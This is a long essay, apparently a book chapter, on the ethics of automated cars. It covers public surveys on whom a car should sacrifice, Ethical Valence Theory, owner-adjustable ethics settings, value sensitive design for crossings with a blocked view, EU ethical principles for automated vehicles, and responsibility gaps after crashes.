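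But the programmer makes the decision in an office, in no danger himself, and it applies to every car that runs the software. We are lenient towards the driver partly because people panic in emergencies, whereas a programmer has months to think. Contissa and colleagues think that no jurisdiction could justify programming a car to kill several pedestrians rather than one passenger. They also note that lawyers dispute whether necessity covers someone who kills one person to save another when his own life is not at stake.

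The third argument, a commercial one, is that people won't buy a car that would sacrifice them. Psychologists have studied this empirical claim for a decade.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in Science in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

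In the third survey, people imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for the participants' own.

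Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to make a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Nearly everybody is a pedestrian some of the time and would be safer if all cars minimised deaths. But each buyer is safest in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else's car minimises deaths. The usual remedy is a law, but participants disliked that too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths. Such a law might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars.

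These surveys presented the sacrifice as certain and in vivid terms, and emphasised the car's general safety much less. Someone who has just pictured her child dying against a wall is probably not thinking the way people do when they buy a car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the very start of a new issue and might not last. People in San Francisco now take driverless taxis every day, and probably few of them ask whom the taxi would sacrifice.

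The same three researchers then joined a much larger project, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Its website showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. The dilemmas came in sessions of 13 and varied nine factors, including the number and ages of the victims, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

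The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, but only weakly. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three broad groups by their answers. The preference for pedestrians was about the same in all three groups, while the preference for the young varied a lot.

The visitors were whoever chose to play, so the results are poor evidence of what any population wants. Because every death was certain, the results also do not show how people would trade a 5% risk against an 8% one. They still count somewhat against strong partiality, since people with nothing at stake leaned slightly the other way. A German government commission had gone further in 2017. Its ninth rule on automated driving states that "parties involved in the generation of mobility risks must not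 sacrifice non-involved parties." Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, read this as forbidding cars to sacrifice pedestrians to save occupants. It is less clear whether someone who has run out in front of the car counts as non-involved.

Later studies suggest that the answers depend heavily on whether people imagine themselves as pedestrians or passengers. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least willing. Everyone became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, but a gap between the two perspectives remained even at the most extreme ratios. A 2025 laboratory study of 34 people, *Event-related potentials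 reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, again found a preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. Takaguchi and colleagues cite a follow-up to the Moral Machine in which about 40% of respondents chose to treat the two groups equally when given that option. The original game never offered that option, so the game may have produced some of the preferences it recorded. Takaguchi and colleagues also cite a survey of 580 people in China. On average, respondents did not prefer saving the most lives to saving the occupants, and they would pay more for a car that saved the occupants.

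The commercial premise therefore has some support, at least as a claim about what people tell researchers. The usual objection is that demand is not a moral reason. A company could not justify weak brakes by saying that customers like a low price. But slower adoption also leads to deaths. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, automated cars would prevent 80% of them if everyone switched, and a passenger-protecting setting would cause one extra death. That leaves 21 deaths. If an impartial setting kept half the drivers in their old cars, there would be about 60. On those numbers, even a committed utilitarian should accept the protective cars. This conclusion depends on the assumption that half the drivers would refuse to switch, which no survey of hypothetical purchases can establish. At most, the argument justifies giving passengers the smallest extra weight that keeps people buying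 the cars.

### Ethical Valence Theory

If partiality is acceptable, a car needs some way to apply it within limits. Evans and colleagues propose one called Ethical Valence Theory. It starts from the idea that everyone near the car has a claim on how it behaves. In ordinary traffic the car can usually satisfy every claim, but when every manoeuvre ends in a collision, it has to choose between the claims.

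The strength of a claim depends on how badly the person would be hurt. For person k, the harm from a given collision is

hₖ = cₖ × |Δvₖ|

where Δvₖ is the sudden change in that person's velocity and cₖ is larger for people whom a given impact would injure more. A manoeuvre may not go as planned, so the car works with the expected harm Hₖ(*a*) of manoeuvre *a*, which weights each possible result by its probability.

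Each person also has a valence, a rank based on how acceptable the public would find putting that person's claim first. In one illustration, young pedestrians rank highest and adult passengers lowest. Evans and colleagues do not insist on that ranking and point out that the German commission prohibits distinctions by age.

Finally, someone chooses a moral profile, the rule that settles conflicts between the people in the car and those outside. They describe two:

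- Risk-averse altruism: among the manoeuvres whose collision would not be severe, choose the *a* that minimises Hᵥ(*a*), where v is the person with the highest valence. If every collision would be severe, choose the *a* that minimises Hₚ(*a*), where p is the passenger.
- Threshold egoism: minimise Hₚ(*a*) unless the risk to someone with a higher valence than the passenger becomes severe. In that case, minimise that person's expected harm.

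A collision counts as severe above a certain difference in speed, such as 25 km/h for hitting a pedestrian or 28 km/h for a frontal crash.

In their worked example, a car carrying three people can go straight into a young pedestrian, swerve left into another car or swerve right into a wall. At 27 km/h, the altruist car hits the wall and the egoist car hits the pedestrian. At 54 km/h, every option is severe, and the altruist car instead hits the pedestrian while the egoist car hits the wall.

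This has some logic, since the altruist will accept bruises for a stranger but not death, and the egoist will not kill a stranger to avoid bruises. But when both sides face severe harm, the altruist profile favours the passenger and the egoist profile favours the pedestrian, and someone who chose egoism is unlikely to want to hit a wall at 54 km/h. The rule also never compares one person's risk with another's. In the 5% and 8% example, with severe injuries and the pedestrian ranked above the passenger, the altruist car stays in its lane and the egoist car swerves, and both would do the same if the pedestrian's risk were 80%.

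Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, turned the valence from a rank into a numerical weight, and this largely solves that problem. One of their new rules is to choose the *a* that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ × Hᵢ(*a*)

With one passenger, one pedestrian and equal injuries, this produces the threshold of 1.6. It also allows many small harms to outweigh one large one, whereas the 2020 version of the theory did not allow different people's claims to be added up. The chapter offers alternatives for those who dislike this change. One, based on Rawls, minimises the largest weighted harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. It also forbids the car to break traffic rules or endanger people who had no part in the situation, for instance by mounting the pavement. Another penalises unequal distributions of harm.

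The other change affects far more journeys. In the 2020 version, the valences mattered only once a collision was unavoidable. In the 2023 version, the car also uses the weights in its ordinary planning, so it slows down or leaves more room near anyone whose claim is stronger than its passengers', such as a cyclist on a narrow road.

Ordinary planning can also be partial unintentionally, because software that accounts for only its own car's risk favours the passengers. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of a car that cuts in front of a slower one. The manoeuvre may carry little risk from the first car's perspective, while the people in the slower car feel that they are in real danger. The paper proposes planning software that can minimise risk from any road user's perspective.

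Evans and colleagues do not specify how large the weights should be. They suggest calibrating them on standard cases where people agree on the right result, but people have not reached that agreement.

### Letting owners choose the setting

Perhaps the owner should decide how much the car favours its passengers. Contissa and colleagues imagine a dial in the car that runs from altruist through impartial to egoist. In the version for uncertain outcomes, the dial's position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on anyone else's. At 0.6 the passenger counts 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as much as a stranger, so the car in the 5% and 8% example would still swerve. It would also swerve at 0.61, but at 0.62 it would stay in its lane.

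The philosopher Jason Millar argues that a car making such choices acts as its user's moral proxy, and that designers should leave the choice to the user where they reasonably can. Many people seem to want a human to decide. In two experiments with 254 and 269 people, reported in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025), participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver rather than to AI.

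Letting buyers choose a car's setting might also increase sales. Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan, who imagined that driverless cars cost the same as ordinary ones and were much safer. In both countries, people were more willing to buy a car if they could choose its setting than if every car had to have the same one.

The ethics researchers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whom Contissa and colleagues also discuss, think that letting owners choose their car's setting would lead to results nobody wants, and that a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's interest. This is the social dilemma again, because if every owner chooses the egoist setting, they are all in more danger when they walk. The Japanese respondents' preference for buying a car that saved pedestrians is a little evidence that owners wouldn't all choose that setting, though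 it is easy to be generous in a survey.

Whether the dial gives the owner control is a separate question. Her setting changes what the car will do, but she chooses it without knowing who will be in the road or what risks the car will estimate, and she can't reconsider in the half second before a crash. Nobody setting the dial could tell that choosing 0.62 over 0.61 would one day determine whether the car protected its owner or a pedestrian.

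Contissa and colleagues describe the choice as a "task (and burden)". They think the necessity defence may protect the owner from criminal liability, because her own life is at stake, though she might still owe damages and would presumably pay more for insurance on an egoist setting. Letting the owner choose answers half of the objection to programmers, since the person choosing is now one of those who would be in danger in a crash. It doesn't answer the other half, because an owner who turns a dial in her driveway faces no present danger and has as long as she likes to think.

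Bonnefon and colleagues had already asked whether a buyer who knowingly picks an algorithm is to blame for the harm it does. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* suggests part of an answer. A user who cannot intervene might still be responsible for taking the risk of using the car, and all users of automated cars take much the same risk. With a dial, that would no longer be true. An owner who chose 0.9 puts strangers in more danger than a neighbour who chose 0.5, and she can fairly be asked to answer for the difference, but not for a sensor that missed the pedestrian or for the manufacturer's decision to offer 0.9. If the manufacturer could escape responsibility by pointing to her setting, she would be blamed for much more than she controlled.

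A regulator could cap the dial, and the manufacturer could describe each setting in expected injuries rather than decimals. That would make the choice fairer, but a lower cap would leave less choice. The idea hardly works for the driverless cars of 2026, because they are taxis and their passengers change with every trip. An app could ask for a setting along with the destination, but a pedestrian's safety should not depend on who hailed the car.

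## Value sensitive design: whose values shape the car, and how they get in

An owner who turns a dial from altruist to egoist is choosing between options that engineers have set. They decided that the dial would trade her safety against a pedestrian's, rather than, for example, her punctuality against a cyclist's comfort. Value sensitive design is a method for making such decisions deliberately, by identifying the values of everyone a technology affects and building them into its design. The information scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn developed it from the 1990s onwards, originally for computer systems.

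Value sensitive design has a conceptual, an empirical and a technical part. In the conceptual part, designers work out who has a stake in the technology, which values matter to them and where those values might conflict. The stakeholders include "indirect" ones, who never use the technology but have to live with it. A car's passenger is a direct stakeholder, and a cyclist in front of the car is an indirect one. In the empirical part, designers use interviews, surveys and observation to find out what the stakeholders actually care about. In the technical part, they examine how a design helps or hinders a value, and change the design. They repeat the three parts several times, because a prototype often reveals a conflict that nobody had thought of.

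Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, recommended the method to the Dutch roads agency. He proposed designing for safety, privacy, access to transport and meaningful human control, and wanted engineers, philosophers, policymakers and stakeholders to start working together while the main options were still open. He also argued that good design, in which he includes laws, can sometimes remove a conflict between values. For example, a car passing a van parked beside a pedestrian crossing has to either delay its passengers or endanger anyone behind the van. A ban on parking near crossings removes most of that conflict.

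### A crossing with a blocked view

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues at Stanford University, including Christian Gerdes and Mykel Kochenderfer, studied the case in which the van is still there. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, the engineers applied a modified version of the method to a car approaching a crossing with a blocked view, and tested the result on a real car on a closed course. Sarah Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes a second round of design and starts from values that human drivers balance, such as safety, legality and mobility.

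The main stakeholders are the people in the car, the pedestrian and the rest of the traffic, according to Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, who extended Thornton's specifications. The difficulty is that the car does not know whether there is a pedestrian at all. Thornton therefore modelled the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when the planner cannot see everything that matters. The car gives a probability to each state the world might be in, acts, checks its sensors and revises the probabilities:

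b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here s is the present state, which includes the car's speed and position and whether someone is crossing, and s′ is the next state. The term b(s) is the car's present degree of belief in s. T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O is the probability that the sensors would report o if s′ were true. The sign ∝ means that the car then rescales the results to add up to 1.

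Suppose the car estimates a 20% chance that someone is crossing, and its camera then detects nobody. If a van blocks so much of the view that the camera would miss a person nine times in ten, the probability falls only to about 18%. If the view is clear and the camera would miss a person one time in twenty, it falls to about 1%. So the car should slow down when its view is blocked, as well as when it detects someone.

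It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Σₛ b(s) × α(s, a)

where α(s, a) is the total reward the car can expect over the rest of the drive if it does a and the true state is s. This is the same kind of weighing by probability as in Keeling's formula, extended over time. The values get in through the rewards.

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, used three of them in a preliminary version:

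- +100 for reaching the end of the road, which serves mobility.
- −50 for moving while someone is on the crossing, which serves both safety and the law.
- −5 for going faster than 6 m/s (22 km/h) when the car sees nobody crossing, which serves safety.

Thornton tested her controller in simulation with a pedestrian hidden behind a large parked vehicle. With a simpler controller, which slowed the car only in proportion to how much of the road was hidden, the car got round the vehicle, sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. Thornton's controller endangered nobody, but it slowed the car to about 2 m/s. At that speed the steering software planned too short a distance ahead to find a way round the parked vehicle, and the car got stuck behind it. Thornton judged this too conservative. When the pedestrian was in plain view, the car barely got round the vehicle, at an uneven speed, and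 then stopped properly at the crossing.

In the version that Kapania and colleagues took from her dissertation, the reward at each moment is the sum of four terms:

r = legality + safety + efficiency + smoothness

The legality and safety terms favor stopping when someone is on the crossing, the efficiency term favors speed when nobody is, and the smoothness term penalizes jerky driving. Kapania and colleagues simulated 750 encounters with this controller and 750 with one of their own, at a crossing without traffic lights. Both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. Thornton's slowed down even for someone who was waiting for the car to pass, in case she stepped out at the last moment. Kapania's kept going, and if she stepped out too late for it to stop, it accelerated and passed at least 2 metres from her.

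Kapania and colleagues count the rival's higher speed as a gain in efficiency. Under the same heading, they require that the car not yield until the pedestrian has started to cross. Respect for the pedestrian suggests almost the opposite. A car that slows early shows a person at the kerb that she can go, so she doesn't have to step into the road to find out. None of the four terms covers this. A designer could add a penalty for approaching a waiting person above a certain speed, but would first have to think of respect as something separate from not hitting people. The researchers also drove a real car, but it braked for a virtual pedestrian, so the trials could measure stopping distance but not what it was like to stand in front of the car.

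Even the legality term changes meaning from state to state. Kapania and colleagues note that the car would have to respond to a pedestrian anywhere on the crossing in California, but only to one on the car's own half in Louisiana.

Assumptions about people the car can't see matter as much as the rewards. Maurer (2023) develops a speed limit for cars passing parked vehicles in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, and points out that such decisions directly affect the risk to pedestrians. Suppose a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². If its designers assume that a hidden person will step out at least 10 metres ahead, it can pass at about 32 km/h and still stop in time. If they assume 5 metres, it has to slow to about 20 km/h.

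### Whether a number can express a value

Taken literally, Thornton's rewards imply that finishing the drive makes up for two moments of failing to yield, and that going too fast past the parked vehicle is as bad as a 10% chance of failing to yield. They include no separate penalty for hitting anyone. Presumably nobody at Stanford holds these views. Engineers pick such numbers to make a car drive sensibly, and multiplying them all by ten would not change how it drives. The car's behavior also depends on its sensors and steering software, so the same penalty of −50 could make one car too cautious and another dangerous. A car's speed near the crossing, rather than the penalty, shows whether it drives respectfully around pedestrians.

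Adding the terms together creates another problem, because a big enough gain in one can make up for a loss in any other, and many people think some values don't work that way. Thornton's dissertation deals with this by matching types of ethics to types of mathematics. Rules that the software may not break correspond to deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Penalties that it may trade off correspond to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Thornton also uses virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to help set the relative weights. She tested this on a car facing an obstruction on a road with a double yellow line. If the line is an unbreakable rule, the car has to wait until the obstruction is gone, but if crossing it only carries a penalty, the car will cross once the penalty for delay is large enough.

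Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that choices of this sort matter far more morally than trolley cases do. That seems right, if only because these choices affect every crossing on every journey. People can at least read a reward function and argue about it. A company that trains a neural network on driving examples puts values in through the examples it selects, and those values are much harder to find afterwards. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* warns that the values in such opaque systems may prove harmful in practice, so it explores more transparent designs.

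But value sensitive design does not determine which values are right. It can lead an engineer to consult pedestrians, who may well want cars to slow down, but passengers will want to get to work quickly. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by asking people for their views and by starting from values that a society has already adopted.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, nearly all in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Their fields ranged from motion planning to ethics and law. The interviewers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance,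 fairness, efficiency, comfort and care for the environment. Some concern manners, such as driving courteously and adapting to local customs. A few are closer to engineering requirements, such as giving a driver enough warning before handing back control. Several of the 13, including care for the environment, came from a single expert.

The experts then watched a video and said what they thought would happen next. In the video, a passenger with an important meeting is in an automated car behind a cyclist going half as fast as the car. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking and there is no safe passing place in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty. Some experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist because its makers had programmed it to obey the law and avoid risk. Others expected a human driver to lose patience and take over. One noted that British law allows drivers to cross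 such lines to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

Some experts also volunteered what the car should do. Only one, the sole expert with a legal background, thought it should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should overtake, arguing that waiting holds up traffic and frustrates passengers, and that a cyclist may find a car following closely stressful.

Suryana and colleagues derive an order of priority from these answers, with safety first. The car may depart from a traffic rule if following it strictly would undermine important values, but only within limits and with a justification. Efficiency, comfort and public acceptance also count, mostly as additions to safety.

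Putting safety first does not settle whether the car should overtake the cyclist. One expert said it should stay behind because overtaking is risky, and another said it should overtake because disrupting traffic is risky. The evidence for how the other values rank is fairly thin, since the interviewers asked for predictions and only some of the experts went on to make recommendations. The experts were also all people who study or build automated cars. Some of them surely cycle, especially the Dutch ones, but they were not chosen to represent cyclists.

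*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) models the same situation in a form closer to software. It represents the priorities of policymakers, passengers and vulnerable road users as mathematical functions that score each path the car might take. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the cyclist's score relative to the passenger's.

Waymo has its own version of this approach in *Being good at driving*, which judges driving by what road users expect of one another, including expectations that go beyond safety. These expectations are a sensible guide as long as they are decent. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts pointed out that drivers in some places routinely ignore the rules at roundabouts, but thought automated cars should still follow the rules.

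### A European list of values

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) starts from values that European countries had already adopted. An expert group advising the European Commission wrote it, and the 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and psychologists. They drew eight principles from the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights: avoiding harm, doing good, dignity, personal autonomy, justice, responsibility, solidarity and inclusive deliberation.

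The group then made 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers. On safety, for example, it wants companies to show improvements against an objective baseline and to design for known kinds of misuse. On data, it asks for privacy protection, audits of algorithms and explanations that ordinary people can follow. On responsibility, it recommends a shared account of each party's obligations to the others, and fair compensation for victims.

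Two of the recommendations apply directly to the crossing and the cyclist. One, which concerns the unequal risks road users face, is that cars should adapt to pedestrians and cyclists rather than the reverse. Thornton compared her controller with an ideal one that always had the pedestrian's position, and noted that in a physical experiment the pedestrian could wear a positioning unit. If everyone wore one, crossings might become safer and faster for cars, but the recommendation rules this out because pedestrians would be adapting to the cars. They would also give up some privacy.

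The other recommendation treats traffic rules as a means to safety. When a rule conflicts with safety, the authorities could change it, let the car break it or have the car hand the decision to a human. The experts suggested something like each of these options in their answers about the cyclist.

Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, discusses the objection that people disagree about values, which he attributes to the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits among others. He had been the group's rapporteur, and he explains its reply that these principles are an uncontroversial place to start because Europe has already adopted them after critical reflection.

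This is half convincing. A carmaker in Stuttgart doesn't need to prove that dignity matters before designing for it, but most disagreement is about particular cases. A company can accept all eight principles and still not know whether its cars should pass cyclists at one metre or at one and a half. The group accepted that people would have to work out the principles in context rather than apply them mechanically. Santoni de Sio adds that, from a global perspective, European values may not be enough.

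A fixed list also depends on who drew it up. The group held six formal meetings, one of them a workshop where researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts commented on a draft. That is not much consultation for a whole continent. Santoni de Sio himself suggests that such discussions may need to systematically include marginal and radical voices and give them some power.

### Autonomy, which automation can widen and narrow

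Personal autonomy is a good test of any such list, because the same car can both support and undermine it. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, distinguish three kinds of autonomy: deciding how one's own car drives, being able to get around and so live the life one wants, and having a say in transport policy.

Automation tends to leave drivers fewer decisions of their own. Drivers rely partly on conscience to decide how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to stop for someone hovering at the kerb. When software makes these decisions, drivers lose the chance to be considerate, though losing the freedom to be inconsiderate matters less. Santoni de Sio points out that carmakers still sell cars that can go well above the speed limit, and that many drivers resist, in the name of freedom, technology that prevents speeding. He notes that even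 the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill thought society could limit a person's freedom when its use directly harms others. Tesla's European customers arguably lost nothing worth protecting when the maximum speeding setting in their cars was lowered.

Automation could give people who cannot drive much more autonomy. A blind woman who now depends on relatives for lifts could go to work, to the doctor or to a political meeting when she chose. Commuters would get their travel time back, and some could live further from their jobs.

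These benefits conflict with the driver's control. Letting drivers keep their decisions favours systems that share the driving with them. But most people who can't drive can't supervise a car either, so they need one that requires no supervision. Santoni de Sio and Fossa see no way to resolve this conflict within the SAE levels and hope that designers will invent new ways of sharing control. Until they do, it seems reasonable to put the blind woman's journey ahead of another person's enjoyment of driving, at least where people who like driving can still buy a car that lets them. Simply adding a term for autonomy to a reward function would probably not capture these considerations, since a term that rewarded doing what the owner wants would also reward a setting that lets the car speed.

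A driverless car doesn't help everyone who can't drive. A taxi with no ramp, and nobody on board to help with a wheelchair, is useless to many of the people with the most to gain. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that the promise will go largely unmet if carmakers and technology companies design mainly for wealthy, able-bodied, neurotypical drivers. Value sensitive design in principle covers everyone a car affects, but designers can consult only the groups they think of, and being consulted gives those groups no power to change the car.

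Santoni de Sio and Fossa take an example from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, in which planners asked citizens which route a new road should take but not whether they needed the road. A taxi company could similarly ask cyclists how much room its cars should leave them without asking whether they want the cars in their streets. The company has little reason to ask the second question, so a city or government that could act on the answer probably has to ask it.

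## Responsibility: who can fairly be blamed when an automated car does harm

Suppose a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist. The company may have asked cyclists how much room its cars should leave, but the injured man will still want to know whose fault the crash was. With most machines, the operating instructions help to settle this. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias explains that instructions transfer control to the owner. They tell her what the machine will do, and by using it as described she accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle sets fire to her house in ordinary use, she is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. He argued that this arrangement would not work for machines that learn.

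### The argument that nobody may be to blame

Matthias's argument has two premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she knew enough to predict it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control what a machine will do if it goes on learning while people use it.

Matthias argues that when a machine that learns from experience does harm, sometimes nobody deserves the blame. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but it could not have predicted this wait, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so morality and the law will have to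 deal with this gap in responsibility.

The argument applies less well to cars than to lifts. Companies generally train their driving software before they release it, so they can test each version at length, and the software doesn't change itself while the car is driving. But neural networks are hard to inspect, and nobody can list in advance every scene that will confuse one.

A bigger weakness is that the argument doesn't separate predicting a particular crash from predicting that some crashes will happen. A taxi company can foresee that its cars will have some crashes, even if it can't foresee the crash with this cyclist. Matthias replies that a statistical forecast is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But we blame a drunk driver for taking a risk, even though he can't predict whom he will hit or whether he will hit anyone. Matthias concedes in a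 footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. For cars it is arguably the main point, because people decide in advance, with time to think, whether to put a car on the road, and they can deserve blame for deciding badly. That still leaves a smaller gap in responsibility, for harms that result from risks it was reasonable to take.

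### Four gaps

"Responsibility" also means several things, and a car can leave one kind unfilled while the others are in order. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

- Culpability is deserved blame. A supplier improves the software that recognises objects, the carmaker's planning software reacts to the change in a way neither company's tests covered, and the car hits a cyclist. Better coordination would have prevented the crash, but no individual could reasonably have foreseen it.
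- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to other people. A woman's car brakes hard on an empty road and the driver behind runs into it. He asks why she stopped, and neither she nor the engineers can tell him.
- Public accountability is the same duty as it applies to officials. A resident asks the vehicle authority why it allowed driverless taxis on the street outside a school. The officials relied on the company's analysis, which the company treats as a trade secret.
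- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote good results in future. A manager sincerely believes that her job is to make hands-free driving pleasant, and that keeping drivers alert is somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only the gap in culpability and overstated the role of learning machines in causing it. Large organisations were already producing such gaps, because many people can each contribute a little to a disaster and have a decent excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A modern car involves even more people and organisations, including software suppliers, other drivers whose data helped to train the system, and the agencies that approve it.

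They think lost culpability matters because people who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and angry people may turn on a scapegoat if no one can fairly be blamed. Filling one gap can leave the others open. For example, a fund that paid every victim automatically would help the cyclist, but it would not tell him why the car hit him or make the manager think about drowsy drivers. Likewise, engineers may be able to explain after a crash what the software did, even though nobody saw the crash coming.

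### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept both of Matthias's premises and agree that some harms will have no culprit, but they deny that this is unacceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same from intelligent machines, provided that the technology reduces both the overall risk and the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible.

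Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this nearly begs the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for driving software is the point in dispute. They also worry that a standard of what is "technologically feasible" could let engineers set the standard for themselves. Courts used to defer to doctors about medical negligence in much the same way, but have become less willing to. These are good reasons to have outsiders set the standard, but they don't show that Simpson and Müller are wrong about a crash that happens after a company has met a decent standard. If the company looked properly for the fault that injured the cyclist and could not have found it, it is hard to see what blaming an engineer would achieve.

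The philosopher John Danaher also does not dispute the premises, but argues that some responsibility gaps are valuable. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and handing such a choice to a machine can spare a person the guilt. A driver who had to choose between her child and a stranger might reasonably be glad that the car had chosen. This argument applies to few crashes. Deciding whether to fix a faulty sensor is not a tragic choice, and a company could easily describe ordinary cost-cutting as a painful dilemma. In earlier work, Danaher also warned that people who want someone to punish for a robot's actions may pick somebody who doesn't deserve it.

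In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists, mainly by rejecting the premise that blame depends on prediction and control, at least as an account of responsibility in general. On his view, holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes asking for reasons and demanding changes, and can extend to new technology. Much of everyday life works this way, as when we ask a colleague to fix a mistake she couldn't have avoided. But this account replaces culpability with something milder. A company can answer questions and update its software without anyone deserving blame, and Matthias could say that this is the situation he described.

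Nyholm disputes the premise that people have lost control. In a 2018 paper he treats automated driving as a collaboration in which humans set the goals, supervise the machine and can change or stop it. Responsibility then belongs to whoever has the senior role, as it does to an officer whose subordinates follow her orders. In a supervised car this is mostly the driver, and in a driverless one it is mostly the company that monitors and updates the fleet. This account works well for driverless taxis, but less well for a driver whose senior role consists only of being allowed to intervene, with half a second to do so.

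More recently, writing about medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, Nyholm and Lang have argued that responsibility gaps are real and create serious moral problems. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. A taxi company, for example, could take responsibility for every crash its software causes, foreseeable or not. The proposal's weakness is that the company could also refuse.

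In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin reject the premise that blame requires control over the particular crash. They would hold users responsible for the shared risk of using autonomous cars. They think burdening only the users whose cars happen to hit someone would be unfair, so they favour sharing the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. If a million owners shared $50 million a year in damage that nobody could have foreseen, each would pay $50. This seems a fair way to compensate victims, but it is a poor way to assign blame, because the owners have done nothing wrong if the risk was reasonable, and the manufacturer took the same risk on a much larger scale and profited from it.

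Another response is to replace the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that existing definitions are defective and splits the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The names suggest a useful distinction between being unable to establish who is responsible and the wrong party having control. In the best-known crashes, investigators found out fairly quickly who had done what, and the problem was mostly of the second kind.

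### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone gives way in a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person can serve a similar purpose in an automated system. By taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's historical cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, she argues, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

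The same crash can produce both a responsibility gap, where there is too little blame, and a moral crumple zone, where too much of it falls on one person. If every engineer and manager has an excuse, the person in the driver's seat is the easiest one left to accuse. But that person is not always a moral crumple zone, because a driver who only had to look up and brake had more than a little power to prevent the crash.

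### The death of Elaine Herzberg

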